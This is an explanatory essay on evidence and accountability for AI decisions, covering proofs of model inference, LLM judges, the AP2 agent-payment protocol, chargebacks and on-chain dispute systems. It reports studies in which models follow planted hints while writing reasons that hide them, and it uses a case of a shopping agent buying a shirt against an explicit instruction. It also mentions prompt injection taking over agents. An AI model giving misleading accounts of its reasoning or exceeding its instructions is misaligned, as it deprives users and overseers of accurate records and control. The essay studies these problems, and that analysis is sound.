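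Seed checks and fingerprints both require the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as a service, finds only one defence against a dishonest provider that customers can run on their own. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical distortion about three times in four. Without a trusted copy, customers can only compare the service's replies with its earlier ones, which reveals a change in the model but not which model the service originally ran.

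### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

The seller may also want to know whether other sellers lost under the same rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on automated decisions about loans, visas and tax audits, addresses this question with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it.

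In the photo case, the operator would first publish a commitment to its rule: the prompt, the definition of a truck, the sample size and the threshold. For each job, it would then publish commitments to the input and the outcome, with a proof that the committed rule turns that input into that outcome. The operator would open the commitments to the seller's own input and outcome for the seller, who could confirm that both are right. Anyone could check that every proof refers to the same committed rule, even if the operator keeps the rule secret. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' summary of a talk on the method, describes the result as an audit log that gives the public immediate assurance that all decisions followed one policy.

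The guarantee is that the same rule applies to everyone, but that rule can still be bad. If the definition counts pickups as cars, sellers whose batches are full of pickups lose more often. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes this objection to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone won't prevent discriminatory outcomes. That seems right, though proof of uniformity would still help a seller who suspects that the operator has a special rule for one favoured buyer.

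In the proof, counting the correct findings and comparing their share with 95% takes very little arithmetic. Proving that a particular model produced the 200 findings takes far more computation, because running the model takes billions of operations for every token.

### What proofs cost, and what attested hardware costs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that the model produced a given reply. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one high-end chip proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes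 72 to 94 times as much chip time as serving the model normally.

Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that FlashProve's default setting proves only one token, the top-scoring one after a given text. That could be enough for a judge that answers each photo with one word at temperature zero. It does not cover replies that involve chance, and someone could cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. Solberg's own system proves the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choices along the way. The software derives the seed for those choices from a number the client supplies, so the server does not pick it. On open models with 30 to 32 billion weights, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

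At that price, proving 200 findings of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $13 on a $200 job, and proving only the fourteen disputed ones would cost about 90 cents. Solberg tested text models, so these figures are only a rough guide for photos. In the photo case, the operator is also both the client and the suspect, so the seller or the escrow service would have to supply the number behind the seed. Otherwise the operator could try one number after another and prove only the reply it liked.

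Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and that version doesn't always agree with the original. At temperature zero, Solberg's version picked the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions in one test. An operator has to use the whole-number version for the actual rulings, or the proof will cover a different model from the one that made them. Each of Solberg's proofs leaks a little of the weights, enough to expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so they suit open models. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

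Song tries to avoid the whole-number version by leaving the normal serving software alone and proving randomly chosen pieces of the computation afterwards. This saves work, but at the default setting a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That tolerance may be acceptable for catching a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but one changed word can reverse a ruling. Song's design also does not stop a provider from trying several random numbers of its own and keeping the reply it prefers.

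Attested hardware adds much less computing overhead. The model runs in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs a certificate that identifies exactly which code is running. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on a well-configured system and 30% to 40% on standard set-ups (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Chrapek and Copik found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on an older Nvidia chip (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025).

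| Method | Extra cost | Models it has covered | What the seller still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times serving cost per chip | A 400-billion-weight open model | The cryptography, and that the code matches the proved design |
| Sable | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Open text models of 30 to 32 billion weights | The cryptography |
| Attested hardware | 1% to 8%, or 30% to 40% if badly configured | Open or closed models on suitable chips | The chip maker, its firmware and the provider's set-up |

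The last column is the main reason to use proofs. Song notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attackers who observe it running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The model marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only attested hardware. Three providers are too few for a general conclusion, but a valid certificate evidently doesn't protect everything around the chip.

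For a $200 dispute, attested hardware looks like the sensible default, with proofs for the few contested findings. With either method, the operator can still run the judge five times and keep only one result, so someone has to fix the sample and count the calls.

### After the provider retires the model

The seller in the photo case may sue years later, after the provider has withdrawn the model that judged the photos. If that model was closed, nobody outside the provider could then replay its decision exactly or compare the model with a trusted copy. Asking the successor model would show how a different model judges the photos, but that isn't evidence of how the first one reached its finding.

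A reviewer can still use the stored replies to recount the 186 and read what the judge wrote about each pickup. Anyone can also check a cryptographic proof later without the weights. Hardware certificates remain useful if somebody kept them, and Miller describes public logs that preserve both the certificates and changes to the code.

The operator has to do the rest while the model is still available. As soon as a complaint arrives, it could rerun the contested photos twenty times each and log how the answers split. It could warn anyone with an open dispute when the provider announces the model's retirement date. An open model avoids much of the problem, because the operator can record the hash of the weights and keep a copy for as long as the seller can sue.

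### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

The photo judge may also write reasons, such as "the open cargo bed is small, so this is a car". Experiments with planted hints suggest that complaints handlers should be cautious about treating these reasons as an account of how the judge decided. Researchers add a line such as "the answer is C" to a question and see whether the model's answer changes and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of these experiments, reports that models usually chose the suggested answer and built an argument for it, but almost never mentioned the hint's influence. In one case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of the model's internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from 4, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to that answer.

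*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues that tested models with six kinds of hint. The models disclosed using the hint in well under 20% of cases. Further training raised that rate at first, but it soon levelled off. The review also reports a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate the problem. A model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily given a false reason, since the reasons it did give may also have influenced its answer.

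Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found frontier models answering "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and justifying each answer. The paper's own experiments changed parts of a prompt to see how the answer changed. In some cases, the model's reasoning left out important parts of the decision.

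Stated reasoning is probably more trustworthy when the task is hard enough that the model needs to write out the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that models often go on writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. One test, used in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), is to put an error into the reasoning and see whether the final answer follows it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning at that point was not controlling it. Naming a vehicle in a clear photo is an easy task, so the judge's stated reasons for those findings may well have had no effect on them.

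A reviewer who has the exact input can test the judge's reasons. For example, the judge may have seen the seller's label before each photo and been swayed by it. The reviewer can run the judge on the fourteen disputed photos twenty times with the label and twenty times without it. If the findings differ, the label mattered, even if the judge's written reasons were about cargo beds. This is a good reason to keep the full input even when the operator also keeps the judge's reasons.

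### How often the judge is wrong

Even if the judge ran once, on a fair sample, it may misread photos. The effect on the score is simple to work out:

```
expected score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g
```

Here a is the true accuracy of the labels, f is the share of right labels that the judge marks wrong, and g is the share of wrong labels that it marks right. If a is 95%, f is 2% and g is zero, the expected score is 93.1%, or about 186 of 200. A seller who met the terms would, on average, get the score in the photo case from a judge that catches every wrong label and rejects one right label in fifty.

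The operator can estimate f by mixing in control photos whose labels several people have already agreed on, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If the judge wrongly rejects 4 of 200 correct controls, f could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. An operator that pools 5,000 controls from many jobs and finds 100 errors can narrow this range to between 1.6% and 2.4%. The pool should come from one model version and one prompt, because changing either may change the error rate.

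Controls give an average, but a judge's errors may not be spread evenly. Some of the biases that *RAILS* lists are easy to test for. To check whether a judge favours an answer for its position, the operator can ask "car or truck?" and then "truck or car?" about the same photo, and flag any finding that changes with the order. A judge's bias towards its own output is harder to detect. If the seller's agent used the same model to write the labels, the judge may repeat the agent's mistakes and mark them correct, which raises g and helps the seller. The record should therefore name the model that made the ruling and, if the seller will disclose it, the model that wrote the labels.

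Suppose the pooled controls give an estimate of 2% for f, and g is close to zero. Dividing the photo judge's score of 93% by 0.98 gives an estimated true accuracy of 94.9%, just under the agreed 95%. The terms don't mention this correction, but an arbitrator who saw these figures would have reason to doubt that the labels fell short.

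## Purchases by shopping agents

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a shopper who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the shopper disputes the charge, the retailer has an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the shopper set.

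The retailer could not have known about the instruction. Many websites let a program act for a customer by giving it an access token, which the customer may have approved weeks earlier. A valid token permits checkout regardless of what the customer has asked for today. The records are also hard to match afterwards, because the retailer may recognize the agent's provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may list the same customer under a different number.

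Two judgments are in dispute here: the agent's decision to buy, and the bank's later decision about who pays for it.

### How a chargeback works

Suppose the shirt cost $27 and the shopper tells the bank that issued the card that the purchase was unauthorized. The bank refunds the $27 and claims it back through the card network from the retailer's bank, which takes it from the retailer. This reversal is called a chargeback. The retailer can accept the loss or send evidence for the shopper's bank to review. If the two sides still disagree, the card network can decide.

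When a customer disputes an agent's purchase, the evidence determines who loses the money. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the issuing bank generally pays first, but it can pass the loss to the merchant unless the merchant proves that the transaction was properly authorized and authenticated. The firm asks how a merchant can prove that when an agent started the payment. The usual evidence is that the order came from the customer's account, device or address. An agent that uses the customer's account leaves much the same traces whether or not the customer wanted the item.

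### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards, where working groups will continue to develop it. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, divides a purchase among five roles.

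| Role | What it does | Who might do it in the shirt case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds goods, assembles the order and places it | The shopper's AI assistant |
| Trusted surface | Shows the shopper what they are approving and collects the approval | A confirmation screen on the shopper's phone |
| Credential provider | Checks the permission to pay and releases a payment token | A digital wallet |
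| Merchant | Signs the final order and checks the permission to buy | The retailer |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment matches the order and processes it | The retailer's card processor |

One company can take several roles, or all five. The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in a message takes control of an agent, so the protocol treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires this precaution.

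A mandate is a signed statement of what the shopper allowed. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Before either is final, the merchant signs a checkout, which lists the items, prices and total. Both mandates then include its hash:

```
checkout_hash  (in the Checkout Mandate) = H(checkout signed by the merchant)
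transaction_id (in the Payment Mandate)  = H(checkout signed by the merchant)
```

A thief can't use a stolen payment mandate for a different order, because the hashes would differ. The payment companies see the merchant, the amount, the card and the hash, but not the list of goods.

### Open and closed mandates

In the human-present mode, the shopper sees the finished order on the trusted surface and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The resulting mandates are closed, meaning they cover one particular checkout.

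In the autonomous mode, the shopper leaves before the agent has found anything, so the approval has to cover a range of possible orders. If the shopper had asked the agent to buy a shirt for less than $30, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the shopper wants and drafts limits for the order and the payment.
2. The trusted surface shows the shopper the limits. On approval, it signs two open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's public key and should expire as soon as is practical.
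3. The agent chooses a shirt, and the retailer signs a checkout for it.
4. The agent fills in two closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The wallet checks the open and closed Payment Mandates against each other and releases a payment token.
6. The retailer checks that the order meets every limit in the open Checkout Mandate, and its processor checks the payment.
7. The retailer and the processor each return a signed receipt.

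A merchant that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can return an error and bring the user back to approve the finished order. In AP2's worked example, the user allows one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission lasts an hour. The merchant's signed checkout comes to $199, so the purchase goes through.

The receipts record whether and when the merchant or processor accepted the mandate, and the hash of the closed mandate it received. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also requires an order number or an error code. The agent doesn't hold the merchant's key, so it cannot forge an acceptance. The receipts therefore supply part of the second account of events that an agent's own log cannot provide.

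Refusals need receipts too, because an agent could otherwise use one open mandate to buy several shirts. AP2 forbids the agent from trying the same open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt was refused. But the agent's own software is responsible for obeying this rule. Two retailers that each receive an order under the same mandate cannot detect the other's order. The wallet, the card network or the processor could detect both, and AP2 allows but does not require them to reject the second payment.

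### Why the merchant's signature has to be random

The payment companies should not be able to work out from the hash what the shopper bought. But the text behind the hash may be easy to guess, as with the photo judge's refund line. A payment company knows the shop and the total, which may leave only a few dozen possible shirts. It can't forge the shop's signature, but it could pose as a customer, request a checkout for each shirt and hash the results. If the shop's signature is always the same for the same text, as with Ed25519, one of those hashes could match.

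ECDSA, another common type of signature, normally mixes a new random number into each signature, so two checkouts for the same shirt have different hashes. AP2's main specification therefore rules out Ed25519 and similar algorithms, but its security page allows them if the checkout contains a long enough random value. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* of UCP, a shopping protocol that AP2 is meant to work with, notes that these rules are inconsistent and that a unique number in every checkout can supply the unpredictability. Requiring a random value in the checkout seems safer than relying on the type of algorithm, since some ECDSA software derives its "random" number from the text being signed and so repeats its signatures too.

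The choice also affects how long the evidence lasts. AP2's published examples use P-256, one of the algorithms on the National Security Agency's December list, so merchants that keep mandates signed with P-256 as evidence have reason to get them timestamped soon. AP2 also accepts P-384 signatures.

### Checking the evidence

Someone deciding a dispute needs both mandates and both receipts. AP2 requires these checks:

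1. Repeat the merchant's checks on the Checkout Mandate: the signatures, the hash of the checkout, and each limit.
2. Compute the hash of the signed checkout again instead of accepting the one supplied.
3. Confirm that the Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate.
4. Check the Payment Mandate, using the checkout hash from step 1.
5. Confirm that the Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

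If all five checks succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The shopper's bank can't run all the checks alone. The payment companies hold the Payment Mandate, but only the shopping agent and the merchant are listed as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate. The bank has to request it from the merchant, which is trying to avoid the chargeback, or from the agent's provider, whose software may have caused the chargeback.

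The merchant's copy may also be incomplete. To protect the shopper's privacy, the agent reveals only the parts of an open mandate that an order requires. If the shopper approved six shirts at three shops, the merchant might see only one shirt and its own name. That is enough to check the order, but a bank trying to understand what the shopper intended would learn more from the whole mandate.

### The shirt under AP2

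If the agent had understood the instruction not to buy, it would not have drafted any mandates. A retailer that follows AP2 must refuse an order without a mandate, so the purchase would have failed. Under UCP, once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither can go back to an ordinary checkout. The agent could still buy the shirt from a retailer that accepts an old access token and has never adopted AP2.

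It is harder to help the shopper if the agent misunderstood the request. Suppose the shopper expected a search, but the agent drafted limits for buying one of six shirts for no more than $29.99. The shopper approves the limits on the screen without reading them closely, and the agent buys the $27 shirt. All the signatures are valid, the price is within the limit, and every check in the dispute procedure succeeds.

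| Question in the dispute | Evidence under AP2 | Does it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the retailer offer, and at what price? | The signed checkout | Yes |
| Was the order within the approved limits? | The limits and the closed mandates | Yes |
| Did this agent place the order? | The agent's signature | Yes, unless someone took its key |
| Did the shopper approve the limits? | The signature on the open mandates | It depends whose key signed |
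| Did the limits match what the shopper asked for? | None | No |
| Did the right shirt arrive? | None | No |

The signatures on a mandate are valid even if the agent misunderstood the shopper. The specification does not cover how the agent interprets the shopper's request, and neither mandate includes the shopper's original words. Version 0.1 of AP2, now superseded, included a plain-language statement of how the agent understood the request, which a bank could have read. The mandate definitions in version 0.2 have no such field. Luitel recommends that the provider keep the original request along with the limits the shopper approved, so that investigators can compare them. That would expose the mistake in the shirt case, provided someone other than the provider can verify that the stored request is genuine.

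The open mandate could include a commitment to the shopper's exact words. The shopper's phone could make the commitment and keep a copy of the words, and either the shopper or the provider could reveal them in a dispute. The bank would then no longer have to trust one side's account of the conversation, though the commitment wouldn't prevent the mistake.

Translating a shopper's request into AP2's limits can also go wrong in less obvious ways. AP2 defines two types of limit for checkouts (which merchants and which items) and eight for payments. None of them can express a request for concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, except as a list of acceptable tickets. "Less than $30" is also ambiguous, since AP2's amount limit applies to the whole payment and the shopper may have meant the price before shipping.

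AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example directly below gives 100.50. A program that follows the definition would read a limit of 3000 as $30, while one whose programmer copied the example might read it as $3,000. The separate budget limit for repeated purchases has no stated unit. A test suite should catch such errors before any real purchase, but a mandate is of little use as evidence if two programs written in good faith interpret its limits differently.

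### Whose key signed for the shopper

AP2 allows two arrangements for the shopper's signature. The shopper can sign with their own key, for example one attached to a bank-issued payment credential. Or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after collecting the shopper's consent, in which case the merchant relies on a list of providers it trusts. The key in AP2's published example of an open mandate is named "agent-provider-key-1", so the example uses the provider's key.

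The provider's signature is weaker evidence against the shopper. If the shopper denies approving the purchase, the signature is a statement by the company whose agent made it. UCP requires such a provider to obtain explicit consent through channels that don't depend on a language model, but the retailer treats the provider's signature as implying that this happened. The provider may also run the trusted surface, so there may be no outside witness to the approval.

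A signature made with the shopper's own key at least shows that someone using the shopper's device or credential approved the limits, though not that the shopper understood them. For a $27 shirt, that added evidence may not justify the extra setup. For a $40,000 transfer, one of Luitel's examples, a bank should probably insist on the shopper's own key and a fresh confirmation.

### What AP2 leaves open

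Version 0.2 does not specify how long anyone must keep a mandate, how a bank retrieves one, or how the bank should use it to decide a dispute. The specification says automatic retrieval of Checkout Mandates would be very useful, and suggests looking them up by the transaction identifier in the Payment Mandate. Until someone builds that, a retailer can lose a dispute because it deleted the mandate, or the provider can fail to find the one document that would help the shopper.

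The specification also doesn't cover delegation between agents. For example, the shopper's assistant might hand the search to a clothing agent, which then places the order. An open mandate names the key of the agent that may use it, so the assistant can't simply pass the mandate on. If the assistant shares its key instead, the record no longer shows which of the two agents bought the shirt.

Luitel proposes a task reference, a random code that identifies one job and appears in the records of every company involved and any agent that receives delegated authority. The reference would confer no authority, so the provider would have to include it in a signed record of what the user approved. AP2's linked hashes already do something similar from the moment of approval, but they don't cover the earlier conversation in which the shopper said "do not buy".

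In Luitel's design, the retailer would check the signed limits before each purchase, and the shopper would get a receipt in plain language. In the shirt case, the receipt would show that the agent had searched three stores and attempted checkout, and that the retailer had blocked the purchase. The shopper could then see that the agent had disobeyed, even though no money moved.

### What the card networks accept as evidence

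Visa's and Mastercard's agent payment systems also attest to the agent and the user's authorization. They share AP2's main gap, which is that an attested authorization can accurately record a misunderstood request. Unlike AP2, the two networks have an established procedure for deciding disputes, which they apply to agents with few changes.

Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, a guide from a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, explains that disputes over agent orders still fall under the existing dispute codes. The code depends on what the cardholder claims and determines which evidence matters. Six codes cover most cases.

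| Cardholder's claim | Visa | Mastercard | What AP2 could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not authorize this payment | 10.4 | 4837 | The signed mandates |
| I cancelled a repeating payment | 13.2 | 4841 | The agreed frequency and number of payments, but not the cancellation |
| The goods were not as described | 13.3 | 4853 | The checkout, to compare with what arrived |

None of these codes quite fits a shopper whose agent misunderstood an instruction. The shopper signed something, so a claim that the purchase was unauthorized looks false, and the shirt matches its description. A bank may still sympathize and refund the money, but the retailer would have strong formal grounds to contest the refund.

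Chargeflow warns merchants that setting up an agent is not blanket approval. It recommends proving consent separately for each disputed order, using evidence of the delegation, the cart the customer approved and the agent's identity. This is a stricter standard than that of a retailer who treats any order from a customer's account as the customer's own. The shirt case supports Chargeflow on this point, though the company sells help with disputes and has an interest in making them sound complicated.

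Since 24 October 2026, Visa has also counted a customer's earlier purchases at more than one merchant under Compelling Evidence 3.0, its rule for answering fraud claims with a history of undisputed orders. This helps a retailer whose first order from a customer comes through an agent. A purchase history is good evidence of the cardholder's identity, so it helps against theft by a stranger and false claims of theft. It doesn't show whether the customer authorized a particular order, because a customer with twenty undisputed orders may still have told the agent not to place the next one.

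### What shops, banks and lawmakers are asking for

Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, at first relied on people to prevent the problem. In July 2025, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (2025), it added a rule to the sites it powers that agents must not complete purchases without a "final human review". This resembles AP2's human-present mode. In the shirt case, a final screen showing one shirt, its price and a button to pay would be much harder to misread than a list of limits.

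On 25 November 2026, Shopify announced that merchants would get more evidence for chargebacks on agent orders, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reported. Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026) had announced in March that merchants who use its payment service could download memos from the cardholder's bank explaining why it opened a chargeback or decided it in the cardholder's favour. These memos are records of disputed judgments, and they let a retailer learn whether the bank found its mandate unpersuasive or ignored it.

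Six banks have called for agent purchases to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). AP2 covers the authority and much of what happened around the payment, but its mandates leave out the request itself, which would decide the shirt case.

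A customer who gives an agent a $3,000 budget for a vacation has not approved each choice within it, such as a hotel that charges for cancellation. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that appeared in September 2026, addresses this gap. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes how the standard records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to. The standard also stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. A $27 shirt from a familiar shop might not need approval, but the log would help in an argument about returns.

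In the US Senate, Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. Luitel explains that it covers "custodial user agents", whose authority to act for a user must be open, documented, limited and revocable by the user. The bill would generally require these agents to log their actions in real time. It also directs NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority and for keeping auditable records. The bill would not expressly require evidence that connects different companies' systems from the request to the outcome. A provider could comply by keeping its own log, and the shopper could still be left with accurate but unconnected records from the provider, the retailer and the payment service.

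NIST's February 2026 draft paper on the identity and permissions of agents addresses an easier problem, agents inside organizations that control both the agents and the systems they use. It doesn't cover the shirt case because it excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, though it leaves room to add public-facing and individual agents later.

### Who should bear the loss

Existing contract law tends to hold the shopper to the purchase. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, a software agent can form a contract for its user but cannot itself be liable. PYMNTS reported in its article on the Legal Context Protocol that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. This rule is simple for the retailer, which can't see the shopper's conversation. Applied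 strictly to the shirt case, it would make the shopper pay for a purchase that the instruction ruled out.

A shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase also depend on whether the shopper paid by credit or debit card, PYMNTS reported from The Clearing House's banking conference in November. At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

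The case for this view is good in the shirt dispute, because the provider had the original instruction, wrote the mistaken limits and can improve the software. None of this is true of the retailer. But a chargeback moves money only between the shopper, the banks and the merchant, so making the provider pay would take a contract, a lawsuit or a new rule. Keeping good records would also hurt the provider, because the shopper's stored instruction is the main evidence against it. A rule that makes providers pay for the mistake should also make them pay when the instruction is missing.

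Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own, PYMNTS reported. The provider of a shopping agent therefore can't blame the agent, and the shopper may not be able to either, if buying through an agent counts as using it. The law doesn't divide the loss between provider and shopper.

AP2 was originally meant to change existing practice as little as possible. Version 0.1 recommends holding a real person or company responsible, usually the user, merchant or card issuer, and the agent only if one of its crucial decisions proves wrong. It distinguishes a wrong item that the user approved in the final cart from one that breaks the user's signed limits, and lets each payment network set its own liability rules. The shirt order fits neither case, because the shopper never saw the final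 cart but the purchase stayed within the limits the shopper signed. Someone still has to decide whether signing badly drafted limits counts as approval.

Others doubt that the law of agents and principals fits at all. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an agent does, so no single principal directs it, and that causation is hard to trace through so many companies. It proposes spreading liability along the supply chain and building technical means of verifying who was responsible. That may be fairer in a large dispute, but a shopper with a $27 dispute needs one company to complain to, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves later.

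A retailer may also object to an agent that the shopper has authorized. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging into users' Amazon accounts at their request. PYMNTS reported that the court found the users' permission insufficient because Amazon had not authorized the access. A shopper's mandate therefore has limited value at a shop that refuses agents.

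There seem to be no public figures yet on how disputes over agent purchases end. PYMNTS reports that only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments, but that measures opinion, not how often agents buy the wrong thing or who pays when they do. Shopify's new evidence had been available for ten days by 5 December, and cardholders often have months to dispute a charge. The most useful early figure would be the share of chargebacks merchants win with and without a signed mandate, with separate results for mandates signed by the shopper's own key. Shopify may be able to compile some of this, since it can see the evidence its merchants submit and the banks' memos.

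## Deals between agents and ratings of agents

A shopper who disputes an agent's purchase can go to a bank. Two agents that trade directly may have no bank or card network between them, so they have to name a judge when they make the deal. Developers have built several systems that let agents do this and that post the rulings on a public blockchain.

### Escrow with one evaluator

Escrow between agents often runs on a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard contract of this kind for the Ethereum blockchain. The proposal is still a draft. In the photo case it would work like this:

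1. The buyer's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the blockchain address of the judge.
2. The two agents agree on $200, and the buyer's agent pays it into the contract.
3. The seller's agent delivers the labels and posts a reference to them, such as the file's hash.
4. The judge either completes the job, which pays the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer. The judge can attach a hash of its reasons.
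5. If the deadline passes without a ruling, anyone can trigger a refund.

The ledger shows the parties, the description, the price, the deadline and the outcome. The labels and the reasons appear only as hashes, and the judge may leave the reasons out, so the seller could see only the word "rejected", with no reasons to contest.

Crapis and colleagues also provide no arbitration, and a rejection is final even if the buyer has named itself as the judge. For valuable jobs, they advise relying on the judge's reputation or a deposit.

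Some smaller details also favour the buyer or the seller. If the judge does nothing before the deadline, the buyer gets a refund, even if the seller delivered on time. The sample code pays the judge's fee only if the judge approves the work, so a judge on those terms has a reason to approve bad labels. The buyer can also attach a program, called a hook, that runs at each step. A faulty or malicious hook can block approval until the deadline, and then the buyer gets the money back. A seller's agent should check these details before it starts work.

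During a challenge window between the ruling and the payment, the contract would hold the $200 for a day or so, and the loser could post a deposit and ask for another decision. Developers have suggested versions of this in public discussions of the proposals. One developer on the *ERC-8183* thread describes a test system in which two of three reviewers decide after seeing the input, the agent's script and the output. Another wants judges to put up deposits and be assigned at random, so that the buyer can't choose them.

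A third developer, writing about the related proposal *ERC-8004*, describes a system for disputes about computation. The two sides repeatedly narrow down where their calculations diverge, until only one step remains and the contract can check it. For a calculation of four billion steps, this takes 11 rounds. The method could catch an operator who misreported what the judge model computed, if the computation is exactly repeatable, but it can't settle questions of interpretation, such as whether a pickup is a truck.

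### Juries and panels of models

Kleros sends that sort of question to people. Anyone can become eligible as a juror by depositing its token, and a random draw, weighted by deposit, picks a small panel. The ledger records the jurors' votes, the ruling and a link to the evidence files, which are stored off the ledger. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and those in the minority can lose part of their deposit. The losing party can appeal by paying for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one.

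If each juror cost $10, panels of 3, 7 and 15 would cost $30, $70 and $150. A seller disputing $200 would probably stop after one appeal.

Larger panels are harder to capture only if the attacker holds a minority of the deposits. Someone with 30% of the deposits would win a majority about 22% of the time on a panel of three, 13% on a panel of seven, and 5% on a panel of fifteen. Someone with 55% would benefit from appealing to a larger panel, since their chance of a majority would rise from 57% on a panel of three to 65% on a panel of fifteen.

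GenLayer, a blockchain, replaces the jurors with language models run by its operators, called validators. This lets a contract depend on a question written in ordinary language. One validator proposes an answer, and the others use their own models to judge whether it is acceptable under a rule in the contract. Anyone who disagrees can post a deposit during a waiting period to bring in a larger group of validators. The process is quick and cheap enough for a $200 job, but five validators running the same model, or models with similar biases, may provide little more independent judgment than one.

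| System | On the ledger | Kept elsewhere, with at most a hash or link | Who decides | Cost of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | Parties, job description, price, outcome | The work and any reasons | One evaluator | No challenge possible |
| Kleros | Votes and ruling | Evidence files | A random panel of token holders | Fees for a larger panel |
| GenLayer | The contract, the accepted answer, the votes | Web pages the models read, unless the contract saves them | A panel of validators' models | A deposit that pays for a larger panel |
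| UMA, on Polymarket | Question, rule changes, proposals, disputes, votes | News reports and voters' discussions | Holders of the UMA token | A deposit, but no appeal from the vote |

UMA, in the last row, has the most revealing public record of contested rulings.

### How UMA decides a bet

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by buying "Yes" or "No" shares, and each winning share pays a dollar. UMA, a separate project with its own token, decides the outcome of most contested bets.

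Originally, anyone who thought the answer was clear could propose it and post a deposit. If nobody objects during a waiting period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. On Polymarket, a first dispute usually resets the question, and a further one can send it to a vote of UMA token holders. The voters first publish commitments to their votes and then reveal the votes, which takes 48 to 96 hours. Voters who get it wrong lose some of their tokens.

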